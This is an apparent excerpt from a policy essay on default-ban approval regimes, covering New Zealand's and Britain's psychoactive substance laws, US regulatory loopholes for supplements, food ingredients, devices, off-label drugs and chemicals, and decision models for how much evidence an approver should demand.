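New Zealand came closest to copying drug approval. Its Psychoactive Substances Act took effect in July 2013 and made every unapproved psychoactive substance illegal. A new authority could approve a product if its manufacturer or importer proved that it posed no more than a low risk of harm.

For about ten months, the authority gave some products interim approval to stay on sale while officials prepared the full scheme. At least one looks like a false approval. The New Zealand Gazette (2014) records that officials revoked the approval of a product called Voodoo in January 2014 because of the risk of harm. Meanwhile, people marched against testing the products on animals, and a petition gained more than 40,000 signatures. In May 2014 parliament cancelled every interim approval. It also barred the authority's expert committee from relying on animal tests to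 approve a product, although the committee could still use them to reject one.

A change in the rules of evidence had turned prior approval into an outright ban, because nobody had an adequate substitute for animal tests and so no product could pass. By the end of 2018 the authority had approved nothing under the full scheme, and the Ministry of Health had noted on its register that no company had applied for a product approval.

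The drugs disappeared from shops, and researchers noted fewer medical emergencies involving synthetic cannabinoids in 2014. But an illegal market then grew. Seizures of synthetic cannabis and its ingredients rose from 206 in 2015 to 501 in 2017, though the total weight went up and down. Courts convicted 7 people of offences under the Act in 2013 and 172 in 2017. The coroner was investigating 40 to 45 deaths provisionally linked to the drugs, all since June 2017, according to VICE's *At Least 40 New Zealanders Are Dead but Synthetics Review Weeks Overdue* (2018).

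The Ministry concluded that the Act had failed to protect people's health, and mainly blamed the animal-testing rule for the lack of lawful products. But it had no reliable hospital data, and its review contains no figures on how many people used the drugs. Intelligence officials also believed that some of the drugs on sale in 2018 were more dangerous than those available when parliament wrote the law. This makes it hard to estimate how many deaths a working approval route would have prevented.

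### Britain's blanket ban

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 sets a default ban without an approver. It bans the supply, for human consumption, of anything that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, tobacco, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already controlled by the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Critics thought the definition was loose enough to cover flowers, perfume and church incense. By 2018, the Home Office had found no sign that the Act had harmed any exempt trade, and the government had not changed the list of exemptions.

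Defendants challenged the Act's definition of a psychoactive substance in court and lost. Some who sold nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, argued that it was a medicine and therefore exempt. In *R v Chapman* (2017) the Court of Appeal rejected this argument for canisters that were not made for medical use and that the sellers intended purely for recreation. The same court held in *R v Rochester* (2018) that the gas was psychoactive within the meaning of the Act. Other defendants argued that laboratory tests could not prove that synthetic cannabinoids were psychoactive, and several Crown Court judges disagreed. Even under a blanket ban, prosecutors still have to prove that the ban covers a substance, by matching each sample to a reference substance and producing evidence of its effect.

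Open sale of the drugs collapsed, and much of the decline came before the Act took effect in May 2016. Six months later, police reported that 31 "head shops", which sell drug paraphernalia, had closed and that 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs. Of 104 British websites that had sold them, 17 said they were moving elsewhere in the European Union, and only 3 of the rest were still active in August 2017.

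Use also fell. In the year before the Act, 0.7% of people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales, about 244,000, had taken a new psychoactive substance. In the following year's survey, the figure was 0.4%, about 143,000. The Home Office thought the Act had probably caused much of the fall, since overall drug use had not gone down. But use among children did not change significantly, and adults used as much nitrous oxide as they had in 2013/14. The household survey also missed prisoners and most homeless people, among whom use of synthetic cannabinoids stayed high.

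Street dealers took over much of the remaining trade. In Manchester they appeared almost immediately, often close to the shops that used to sell the drugs. The Beckley Foundation, which campaigns for drug policy reform, argued in *A Response to the Government Review* (2018) that the Act had merely displaced the market. There is less evidence on whether users switched to other drugs. Deen and colleagues found that deaths involving novel stimulants fell by 78% in the three years after the Act, while deaths involving cocaine rose by 78%, from 1,346 to 2,393. The matching percentages are probably a coincidence. Novel stimulants turned up only 44 times in six years of post-mortem tests, so people switching away from them can hardly explain a thousand extra cocaine deaths.

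In England and Wales, deaths from the new drugs fell at first, then climbed far above their old level. A minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Debate* (2018) gave totals of 114 for 2015 and 123 for 2016. The Week's *What are legal highs and has the government ban worked?* reports 61 for 2017. The latest figures, in the Office for National Statistics' *Deaths related to drug poisoning in England and Wales* (2026), are 312 for 2024 and 308 for 2025. The office also counted 95 deaths involving synthetic cannabinoids in 2025, the most on record, and 150 involving nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids. In Scotland, by contrast, deaths involving drugs covered by the Act rose from 125 in the year before it to 304 in the year after, mostly because of etizolam, a sedative that people often took with heroin or methadone.

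These totals mix different drugs, including some that the UK had banned by name years earlier. Deen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by counting only drugs that were still uncontrolled just before the Act. They found these drugs in 91 people who died in the three years before it and 202 in the three years after. (Their paper gives this as a 222% increase, but it is 122%.) Deaths involving only other drugs rose by 8%. Of the people who died after the Act, 66% had lived in the most deprived areas, up from 50% before it. Coroners may have become better at recognising the new drugs, which would explain some of the rise in recorded deaths.

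### What the bans closed and what they left open

One official aim of the 2016 Act was to end the "cat and mouse" game in which a new drug appeared whenever the government banned an old one. Before May 2016, if a chemist altered a banned drug, shops could lawfully sell the new version until officials caught up. Afterwards, supplying the altered drug for people to take was illegal from the day it was first made. This closed the loophole, because a new drug is a loophole only if someone can lawfully sell it. New drugs still appeared, however, and the Home Office judged that the Act had not achieved its aim, because its testing programme found eight new substances in 2016/17, as many as in the year before. A Welsh testing service did see less variety, with 73 new psychoactive substances in the year after the Act, compared with 128 in the year before.

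A default ban removes the incentive to search for unlisted variants of a drug only if the law treats them as severely as listed drugs. The UK treated them more leniently. In 2017, people jailed in England and Wales for possessing a psychoactive substance with intent to supply it got 10 months on average under the 2016 Act. Average sentences for production and supply offences under the 1971 Act ranged from 15 to 45 months, depending on the class of drug. The 2016 Act also made possession for personal use an offence only in prisons and other places of custody. The Home Office suggested that chemists might still be altering molecules to avoid the 1971 Act because of this difference in treatment, or to avoid the laws of other countries.

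The sellers who gave up were mostly those who needed to stay within the law. A shop has a lease, a bank account and an address that the police can visit. Hundreds of retailers stopped selling the drugs even though the police forces that answered a Home Office request had issued only nine formal notices and the courts had made no orders. Dealers who already sold heroin had much less to lose. In 2017, England and Wales had 215 prosecutions under the 2016 Act and about 42,000 under the 1971 Act. The problem was worse in prisons, and the number of adults in custody receiving treatment for the new drugs rose by a third in a year. Humphries (2022), in *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, sees a gap between politically expedient legislation and real reductions in harm.

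An approval route could have given more sellers a reason to obey, since a company with an approved product has a lawful business to protect and benefits when its illegal rivals are shut down. New Zealand had such companies for ten months and then cancelled their approvals, so neither country has shown how a working approval route would affect an illegal drug market. In any case, drug companies and electricity utilities are more like the shops than the dealers. They depend on hospitals, insurers and grid connections, so they can't switch to selling from car boots, as some suppliers in north-east England did after the ban.

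## Where loopholes reopen: definitions, exemptions and shortcuts

When a regime forbids by default, a firm that does not want to apply for approval or drop its plans can sometimes find a version of its product that legally needs no approval, or only a cheaper check. Firms therefore search for gaps in the rules that determine what can skip full review. Deemed approval creates one such gap, and American law has at least five others.

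| Edge | American example | What lets a product skip full review |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Dietary supplements | The maker's choice of ingredients and label |
| Exemption | Food ingredients "generally recognized as safe" | The maker's own conclusion that experts agree |
| Equivalence | Medical devices under section 510(k) | An FDA finding that the device resembles an earlier one |
| New use | Off-label prescribing | A doctor's judgement |
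| Grandfathering | Chemicals already in use in the 1970s | The date |

### Supplements and the definition of a drug

American law defines a drug largely by what its seller intends it to do. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 classifies vitamins, minerals, herbs, amino acids and similar products as food, as long as people swallow them and the label doesn't claim that they treat or prevent a disease. A company can sell a capsule labeled "supports healthy joints" without prior approval, but it would need an approved new drug application to sell the same capsule for arthritis.

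The same molecule can fall on either side of the line between drugs and supplements. In the late 1990s, Pharmanex sold capsules of red yeast rice that contained lovastatin, the active ingredient of a prescription cholesterol drug. The FDA decided in 1998 that the capsules were an unapproved drug, because the 1994 law does not let companies sell something as a supplement if the FDA approved it as a drug first. A district court disagreed, but an appeals court sided with the FDA in 2000.

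Supplements don't need prior approval, so the government has to show that one is unsafe before it can remove it. Ephedra, a herbal stimulant, was popular for weight loss. The FDA proposed limits on the dose in 1997 but did not ban the herb until 2004, by which time it had reports linking ephedra to about 155 deaths. Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market by listing what its maker had not shown, but the FDA had to produce the evidence against ephedra itself, and people kept taking the herb while it did so.

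There is still a good argument for exempting supplements from approval. Nobody can patent vitamin C, so no company could recover the cost of the trials that drug approval demands. An approval requirement would probably take many cheap and harmless products off the shelves without producing any evidence about them. In 2015 Geller and colleagues estimated in the New England Journal of Medicine that supplements caused about 23,000 emergency department visits a year in the United States, which is not many for products that around half of American adults take. But the exemption now covers far more products than it did when Congress wrote it. The FDA estimates that the market grew from about 4,000 products in 1994 to between 50,000 and 80,000 by 2019.

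In 2006, Congress required supplement makers to report serious adverse events, after it emerged that the leading ephedra company had withheld thousands of customer complaints. The FDA now learns of harm sooner, but it still has to prove that a product is unsafe.

### Ingredients that their makers declare safe

Congress required approval for food additives in 1958, but it exempted any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe for its intended use. Without some such exemption, even salt would have needed approval. According to FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the economic analysis for a rule the agency proposed in 2026, an exempt ingredient needs evidence of the same quantity and quality as an additive does, and the essential safety data must be public. But the maker can decide for itself whether its ingredient meets this standard, and does not have to tell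 the FDA.

Companies could once petition the FDA to confirm that an ingredient was exempt. According to the National Consumers League's *New Food Policy Reforms Are a Step Forward for Consumers*, these petitions took so much of the agency's time that it switched to voluntary notices in 1997. By March 2025, the FDA had filed 1,309 notices.

Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have declared safe without sending a notice. A 2011 study, based partly on interviews with the food industry, put the number at 1,000. The FDA took that as its minimum, assumed a maximum of 3,000 and used the midpoint of 2,000 as its main estimate. If the midpoint is right, the agency has received notices for only about 40% of the ingredients companies have declared safe. The estimate leaves out 1,740 flavourings that the flavour industry's own expert panel has evaluated.

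Of the 1,215 notices that the FDA had dealt with by March 2025, it found only 23 to have an insufficient basis, and it stopped evaluating another 231 at the companies' request. Since notification is voluntary, a company that withdraws its notice can still sell the ingredient based on its own safety conclusion. The low failure rate may mean that most exempt ingredients are safe, but companies with weak evidence also have little reason to submit it.

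The FDA may learn of a dangerous ingredient only after people fall ill. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported illnesses after eating a frozen lentil dish from Daily Harvest. The suspected cause was tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA concluded in 2024 that the flour did not qualify for the exemption and was therefore an unapproved additive.

This exemption also weakens the rules for supplements. A company must notify the FDA 75 days before it sells a supplement containing an ingredient that was not on the market in 1994, unless the ingredient is already in the food supply. It can therefore declare the ingredient safe, put it in a food, and then use it in a supplement without notifying the FDA. Akin Gump's *A New Recipe for GRAS* notes that many supplements rely on ingredients that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS).

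In March 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the FDA to explore ending self-declaration. The FDA's proposal of 10 August 2026 would instead require companies to notify the agency of their conclusions (NutraIngredients, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*, 2026). Companies could still sell an ingredient before and during the notification process (Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues, *From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). At a webinar in October, officials repeated that the exemption from approval would stay (Sherman, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*, 2026).

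Consumer Reports' *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026) objects that a company could ignore even this duty and keep its product on the market, because the FDA would merely take the missing notice into account when choosing which ingredients to review. Kelley Drye's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* questions whether the agency has the capacity to run the programme, or the legal authority to require notices at all. Food Processing's *New Details Emerge on FDA's GRAS Rulemaking* considers lawsuits virtually certain and describes a Senate bill that could give the FDA that authority.

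The public can comment on the proposal until 9 December 2026. According to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole*, if the FDA adopts the proposal unchanged, companies would have to start notifying it about 20 months after the final rule appears. New ingredients would still be permitted by default, but the FDA would at least know which ones people were eating.

### Devices that resemble earlier devices

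Congress extended FDA review to medical devices in 1976 and sorted them into three classes by risk. It meant the riskiest class to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. Makers of most other devices could use a shortcut, named after section 510(k) of the statute, by showing that their device was "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on the market. The first predicates were devices sold before the 1976 law. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) describes the shortcut as a temporary measure that Congress provided to help the FDA with the huge task of classifying everything already on sale.

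The shortcut under section 510(k) became the normal route for medical devices. Emergo by UL's *US FDA issues 2025 annual report medical device regulatory activities* lists 3,238 clearances by this route in 2025. The FDA also granted 41 original premarket approvals that year and 27 requests under De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The shortcut accounted for about 98% of the three groups combined.

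A device that gained clearance by resembling a predicate can serve as the predicate for the next one, so small differences can add up over a long chain. If reviewers could not detect a rise in risk of less than 10%, each device could look equivalent to the one before it, yet after ten generations the risk could be about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) its original level. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* adds that the FDA has never clearly defined some of the terms reviewers use to judge equivalence, and that significantly altered and even novel devices have been cleared as a result.

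The best-known chain leads to the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball and socket made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. The FDA cleared it without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 different socket components. In England and Wales, about 13% of patients with the hip needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. By the time DePuy recalled it worldwide in 2010, about 93,000 people had received some type of ASR hip, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

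DePuy also made a version that capped the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. According to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, both versions reached European patients through a similar equivalence rule, but the FDA never approved the capping version for sale in the United States. Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan (2012), in *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, still put the number of Americans who received metal-on-metal hips from any maker at more than 500,000, and reported that nearly half of one type failed within six years.

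Congress had not intended high-risk implants to take this route for long. In 1990 it told the FDA to draw up a schedule for moving them to full approval, but Ardaugh and colleagues found that 19 types of high-risk device could still use the shortcut at the end of 2012. The FDA began to require full approval for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016, forty years after the original law.

A maker can cite as a predicate a device that another company has voluntarily recalled, as long as the FDA did not formally remove it from the market and no court found against it. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined devices that had been through the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 had a predicate with a recall of the same class. Devices descended from such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to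 face a serious recall as devices with matched predicates that had no such history. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* studied 51 hip devices that the FDA had authorised in a single year and linked 32 of them, directly or through a chain, to predicates recalled for faulty design.

*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls* covers 35,176 devices cleared through the shortcut, of which 93.9% cited only predicates with no ongoing recall. About 11% of all the devices were later recalled. MedTech Dive noted that in the same research, devices with older predicates had fewer recalls, which lends some support to the idea that a long record of use counts as evidence.

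Recalls alone also do not show that the shortcut produces worse devices than full approval. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* attributes 97.3% of recalls between 2008 and 2017 to devices from the shortcut, but those were the great majority of all devices. Over nine years, a device from the shortcut had a 12.6% chance of a recall, compared with 32.0% for one with full approval. The rate is presumably higher for full approval because it covers pacemakers and heart valves, which can fail in more serious ways than a surgical retractor. A fair test would send similar devices through both routes, and nobody has run one.

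The best defence of the shortcut is that most devices are minor variations on familiar ones. An approver that grants 41 full approvals a year could not demand clinical trials for 3,000 more devices, and patients would gain little from a trial of a slightly longer catheter. Serious failures are also rare in some fields. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that only 11 of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared through the shortcut had a recall of the most serious class.

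The FDA has tried to improve the choice of predicates. Its draft guidance from September 2023 advises makers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or a recall for faulty design, as summarised in MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 510(k) Predicate Best Practices*. But guidance is not binding, and MedTech Intelligence's *The 510(k) Pathway in 2026* still described the final version as forthcoming. The Institute of Medicine wanted a more thorough change. Its committee concluded that the process could not become a real evaluation of safety and effectiveness while any previously cleared device could serve as the standard, as quoted in Policy & Medicine's *Institute of Medicine Report Medical Devices and the Public’s Health* (2011).

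### Drugs that doctors prescribe for other purposes

American doctors can prescribe an approved drug for uses that are not on its label. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that 21% of prescriptions for 160 common drugs were off-label, and that 73% of these had little or no scientific support. A doctor who prescribes off-label is judging whether the drug will help a patient with a different disease, at a different dose or in combination with something else, and the regulator has not reviewed that use.

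Off-label use has benefits that the other gaps mostly lack. Companies seldom run trials in children or pregnant women, or for rare diseases, so a ban on off-label use would leave many of these patients without treatment. Doctors also discover new uses for approved drugs. In 1998, for example, the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy. Within a year, researchers had shown that it shrank tumours in some patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who had run out of other treatments. Doctors prescribed it widely for myeloma for years before the FDA added that use to the label in 2006, and many of those patients would have died before then if the law had confined the drug to leprosy.

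The risk of off-label prescribing depends largely on how good the evidence for the use is. Eguale and colleagues followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec and reported in 2016 that off-label prescriptions had a 44% higher rate of adverse events than approved ones. When strong evidence supported the off-label use, the rate was about the same as for approved uses.

American law mainly restrains the company, which may not market a drug for unapproved uses. Without that rule, a company could win approval for the use that was easiest to prove and then advertise the drug for any other. In 2017 Celgene paid $280 million to settle claims that it had promoted thalidomide and a related drug for unapproved cancer treatments, without admitting wrongdoing. Large settlements have not ended the practice, and in 2012 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects some truthful off-label promotion.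 Congress has also offered companies six more months of market exclusivity if they test drugs in children, which gives them a financial reason to supply some of the missing evidence.

The approver can also attach safeguards to the drug itself. The 1998 approval of thalidomide required doctors, pharmacists and patients to register, and women who could become pregnant to take regular pregnancy tests. These rules applied whether the patient had leprosy or cancer. They worked because the FDA already knew the main danger, which did not depend on the disease.

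### Chemicals that were there first

When the United States began to screen new industrial chemicals in the 1970s, about 62,000 were already in use. The Toxic Substances Control Act let companies keep making them without a review. To restrict one, the EPA had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos and issued it in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later. The EPA did not ban chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still being imported, until 2024.

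Grandfathering is easy to justify, because much of American manufacturing would have had to stop if Congress had made every existing chemical unlawful until the EPA approved it. Years of use also provide some evidence of safety, though a chemical that causes cancer after thirty years can easily look safe after ten. But grandfathering puts safer substitutes at a disadvantage, because a company that wants to replace an old solvent with a safer one has to put the new one through a review that the old one never faced.

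The European Union had the same problem on a larger scale, because it had exempted about 100,000 chemicals that were on its market by 1981. In 2007 it replaced that system with a regulation called REACH, whose central rule is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, whether the substance is old or new. To avoid shutting down the industry, the EU staggered the deadlines, from 2010 for the largest-volume and most hazardous chemicals to 2018 for the smallest-volume ones. By then companies had registered more than 21,000 substances.

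REACH requires companies to produce the evidence on their chemicals, but it does not require prior approval for most of them. The European Chemicals Agency checks that a registration is complete and gives it a number, without first judging whether the chemical is safe. Only a few dozen substances of very high concern need authorisation for each use. In 2018, German officials who examined registrations for the highest-volume chemicals found that about a third did not meet the data requirements. The EU then raised the share of registrations that the agency must check in depth from 5% to 20%. Polymers and anything below one tonne a year do not need registration.

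The American reform of 2016 required the EPA to review existing chemicals in order of priority and no longer made it choose the least burdensome remedy. But a company can still sell an existing chemical while it awaits review, whereas under REACH, a company that missed its registration deadline had to stop selling.

### The price of a wide perimeter

All five gaps exist partly because nobody could review everything. Suppose companies launch 10,000 products a year, of which 100 are harmful, and the approver can examine 600 properly. If every product needs approval, the approver will either fall far behind or stop reading applications carefully. So the drafters exempt products that look safe. Suppose the exemption works well, correctly sorting 95% of both the harmless and the harmful products. The approver then has 590 products to examine, 495 of them harmless, and only 5 harmful products reach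 the market without review.

The drafters could tighten the exemption. Suppose a stricter version catches 99 of the harmful products, but only 80% of the harmless ones still qualify. The approver now has to examine 2,079 products, more than three times as many as it can handle. That includes 1,485 more harmless products than before, to catch 4 more harmful ones. Each further tightening is likely to add even more harmless products for each harmful one caught, because the exemption already sorts the easiest products correctly.

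These figures assume that companies don't design their products to fit the exemption. If the makers of 40 of the 95 harmful products under review find a way to qualify, the number that escape review rises from 5 to 45. The exemption would be as accurate as before for the products its drafters had in mind, but not for those designed to fit it. Any exempt product is permitted until somebody proves that it causes harm.

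How many companies use a loophole depends on how much it costs them. Rewording a supplement label costs almost nothing, as does declaring an ingredient safe if no official will check. Redesigning an implant to resemble a predicate costs more, and a new chemical cannot qualify for an exemption that requires it to have been on the market in 1975. Numerical limits fall in between. A firm can make slightly less than a tonne of a chemical, or train an AI model with slightly less computing power than a threshold allows, but it gives up the extra production or computing power.

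## Deciding an application, and what wrong refusals cost

An approver could avoid every false approval by refusing every application, or every false refusal by approving them all. If it does neither, it has to decide how much evidence is enough for approval.

### The break-even point

Suppose a product is either safe or unsafe, and the approver must decide today. A safe product brings the public a net benefit of B, an unsafe one does a net harm of H, and refusal does neither. If the approver thinks the product is safe with probability p, approval is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average. That is more than zero when

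p > H / (H + B)

If B is 10 and H is 90, the cutoff is 90/100, so the approver should approve a product when it is more than 90% sure the product is safe. If B is still 10 but H is 9,990, the cutoff rises to 99.9%, and the approver can accept only a one in a thousand chance that the product is unsafe, instead of one in ten.

The rule also shows the loss from excessive caution. An approver who is 95% sure of the first product but refuses it gives up an average gain of 5 (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90).

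The FDA reasons in a similar way without using a formula. Its 2005 guide for drug companies, *Premarketing Risk Assessment*, explains that the agency may accept less uncertainty about a drug's risks when the drug has shown fewer benefits. Drugs for life-threatening diseases usually need smaller safety studies.

But refusal can also do harm. Mulligan (2022) points out in *Peltzman Revisited* that many people use unapproved treatments while they wait for an approved one, and that some of those treatments may be unsafe or useless. If refusing the first product does harm worth 5 in this way, its cutoff falls from 0.9 to 0.85.

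### How many clean trials it takes

The same figures can describe a product that usually works but occasionally fails. Suppose each use gains 10 if the product works and loses 9,990 if it fails. The product then breaks even if it fails once in 1,000 uses, so the approver wants to know whether the failure rate is below 0.001.

If the true failure rate were 0.001, the chance of n independent trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 2,995 trials. The approver therefore needs about 3,000 clean trials to rule out a failure rate above 0.001 with 95% confidence. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the highest plausible failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.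 A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above 3%.

A single failure raises the number of trials needed from 3,000 to about 4,700. The trials also have to resemble real use, since repeating one easy case 3,000 times reveals little about difficult cases.

Drug trials often involve fewer people than this. For drugs taken long-term for non-life-threatening conditions, the FDA's guide generally recommends giving the drug to 1,500 people, at least 300 of them for six months and 100 for a year. By the rule of three, seeing no cases of a side effect in 1,500 people rules out a rate above 1 in 500. But if the side effect takes a year to appear, seeing no cases among the 100 long-term patients rules out only a rate above 3 in 100. The guide accepts that some risks will become apparent only when tens of thousands or even millions of people take the drug.

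The rule of three gives a worst-case failure rate, but the break-even rule needs an average one. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a better single estimate, which is about 1 in 7,500 after 3,000 clean trials. If the approver instead starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, the average estimate falls to 0.001 after 998 clean trials. Asking for 95% confidence therefore triples the testing in this example.

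### Why an approver waits

The break-even rule assumes that the approver must decide today, but an approver can usually wait for another trial. Suppose the approver is 92% sure that the first product (B = 10, H = 90) is safe. Approving it now is worth 2 on average. Another trial would take a year and show whether the product is safe, but the delay would reduce the product's benefit by a tenth. If the approver waits and approves the product only if it is safe, the average value is about 8.3. Waiting is therefore much better, even though the product has passed the break-even point. With these numbers, the approver should wait until it is about 99% sure.

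Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, built a mathematical model of approval around this value of waiting. The approver revises its estimate of the product's danger as test results come in, and approves the product once the estimate falls below a barrier. The barrier is strict at first, when a few lucky results could mislead the approver, and relaxes as uncertainty shrinks, eventually reaching the simple break-even point.

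In this model, approvals almost never come quickly, and some products wait forever. The approver doesn't need the power to refuse. Carpenter notes that the FDA called some drugs "not approvable" and let the companies come back with more data, but never formally rejected a drug.

In Carpenter's account, the approver is protecting its reputation. It treats approval as irreversible, even though a real agency can recall a product, because the public will remember who approved it. It decides faster when a disease is common, when patients have no other treatment and when they are politically organised. Campaigners for AIDS drugs sped up the FDA's decisions in the 1980s and early 1990s.

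### When the applicant chooses how much to test

In practice, the applicant pays for the tests and can stop them at any time. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant who profits equally from approval whether the product is good or bad. It compares three arrangements, which roughly follow the history of American drug law.

In the first, the applicant can apply only once, and whoever judges the product must answer yes or no. This resembles the early twentieth century, when companies chose what evidence to present and doctors decided whether to use the drug. The applicant tests until the evidence just reaches the break-even point, then stops and applies.

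This can wipe out the public's entire gain from testing. Suppose 100 applicants each have a product, half the products are safe, B is 10 and H is 90, and testing is free and instant. Applicants keep testing until their product appears 90% likely to be safe or is clearly unsafe. All 50 safe products get approval, but so do 5 or 6 unsafe ones that had a run of good results. The safe products bring a benefit of 500 and the unsafe ones do about 500 in harm, so the public does about as well as if nothing had been approved.

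In the second arrangement, the approver can send the applicant back for more evidence, as the FDA could after 1938. Because the applicant pays for the extra tests, the approver demands more evidence than the break-even rule requires. The higher standard makes testing less worthwhile, so applicants give up sooner when early results are poor. Some of the products they abandon are safe, which has the same effect as a false refusal.

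An approver can reduce this problem by committing to a standard before testing starts. This is the third arrangement, and it resembles the system after 1962. Henry and Ottaviani show that the approver should commit to a lower standard than it would otherwise insist on later, because this encourages applicants to keep testing. Both sides do better with the commitment than without it. The FDA's written agreements on trial design serve a similar purpose.

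If testing is cheap and delay does little harm, the third arrangement is best for society. But if testing is expensive enough or delay does enough harm, the first is better, even though it gives the applicant the most control. It lets more bad products through, but applicants abandon fewer good ones, and the good products reach people sooner.

This result calls for caution because Henry and Ottaviani count the company's profit as part of society's gain, which makes their ideal approver more lenient than one that cares only about patients. They also assume that applicants can't fake or hide results, but Merrell did so with its animal data for MER/29.

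### New drugs after the 1962 law

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the first well-known estimate of the cost of drug approval. By his count, companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, after the 1962 amendments.

According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile of Peltzman, he found that the law and the FDA's enforcement of it had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the proportion that didn't work. He also found that weaker competition added $50 million a year to the price of drugs. The largest loss was from sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented, which he put at a net $300 million to $400 million a year.

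It is hard to say how much of the drop in new drugs the law caused. Thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law. Drug research also became less productive in Britain during the 1960s, though by less than in the United States. New combinations and versions of existing drugs were already declining in the United States, from 352 a year in 1955–58 to 239 in 1959–62. That decline can't explain the whole drop, because the number of drugs with new active ingredients had held steady until the law passed.

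Counting drugs also gives a minor variation on an antihistamine the same weight as a new cancer treatment. FDA officials argued at the time that the supply of important drugs had hardly changed. Peltzman's dollar figures have another weakness. He inferred the value of drugs partly from what people had been willing to buy, but Congress had passed the law because it thought doctors and patients often couldn't tell whether a drug worked. Economists also debated his study in print, starting within two years with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. A 1977 essay on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that policymakers gave studies of this kind an "exceedingly chilly reception".

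The 1962 law probably hurt small companies most. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon identified the new rules as a major cause of rising costs and risks in drug research, and found that innovation was becoming concentrated in large multinational firms. Carpenter cites a 1990 study by Thomas that found the law reduced innovation more at small firms than large ones.

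Critics in the 1970s also complained of a "drug lag". A 1985 article from the Cato Institute reports that developing a drug took a couple of years in the early 1960s and most of a decade by the mid-1970s. The estimated cost had risen to $24 million, 10 to 20 times the earlier figure. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that new drugs more often reached British patients first. Doctors in Britain could prescribe propranolol, the first widely used beta blocker, from 1965. The FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973 or for high blood pressure until 1976.

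A lag can also protect people. American patients avoided most of the harm from thalidomide because the United States lagged behind Europe. But a lag can protect patients in this way only if another country uses the drug first.

The American lag did not last. Downing and colleagues reported in 2012 that about 64% of the new drugs that both the United States and the European Union had approved over the previous decade had reached the American market first. The FDA still required prior approval, so the lag of the 1970s was not an unavoidable result of forbidding drugs by default. Congress had meanwhile given the agency more reviewers and stricter deadlines.

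### One error threshold for every disease

A drug trial can mislead the approver by making a useless drug look effective or an effective drug look useless. Trial designers usually limit the chance of the first error to 2.5%, whether the drug treats hay fever or pancreatic cancer. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) points out that medicine took such limits from other industries, especially manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does much less harm.

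They calculated a separate limit for each of 25 deadly diseases. They measured harm on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death, and assumed that the side effects of a useless drug do each patient 0.07 of harm. They counted the harm to each patient of refusing an effective drug as the full severity of the disease, which they put at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. On these figures, a pancreatic cancer drug would pass the break-even rule if it were more than about 9% likely to work, and a prostate cancer drug if it were more than about 58% likely to.

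Montazerhodjat and Lo then assumed that half of all drugs entering these trials work. They looked for the trial size and error limit that would cause the least total harm, including harm to patients in the trial and to those waiting for the result.

| Disease | Severity | Best limit on approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
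| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

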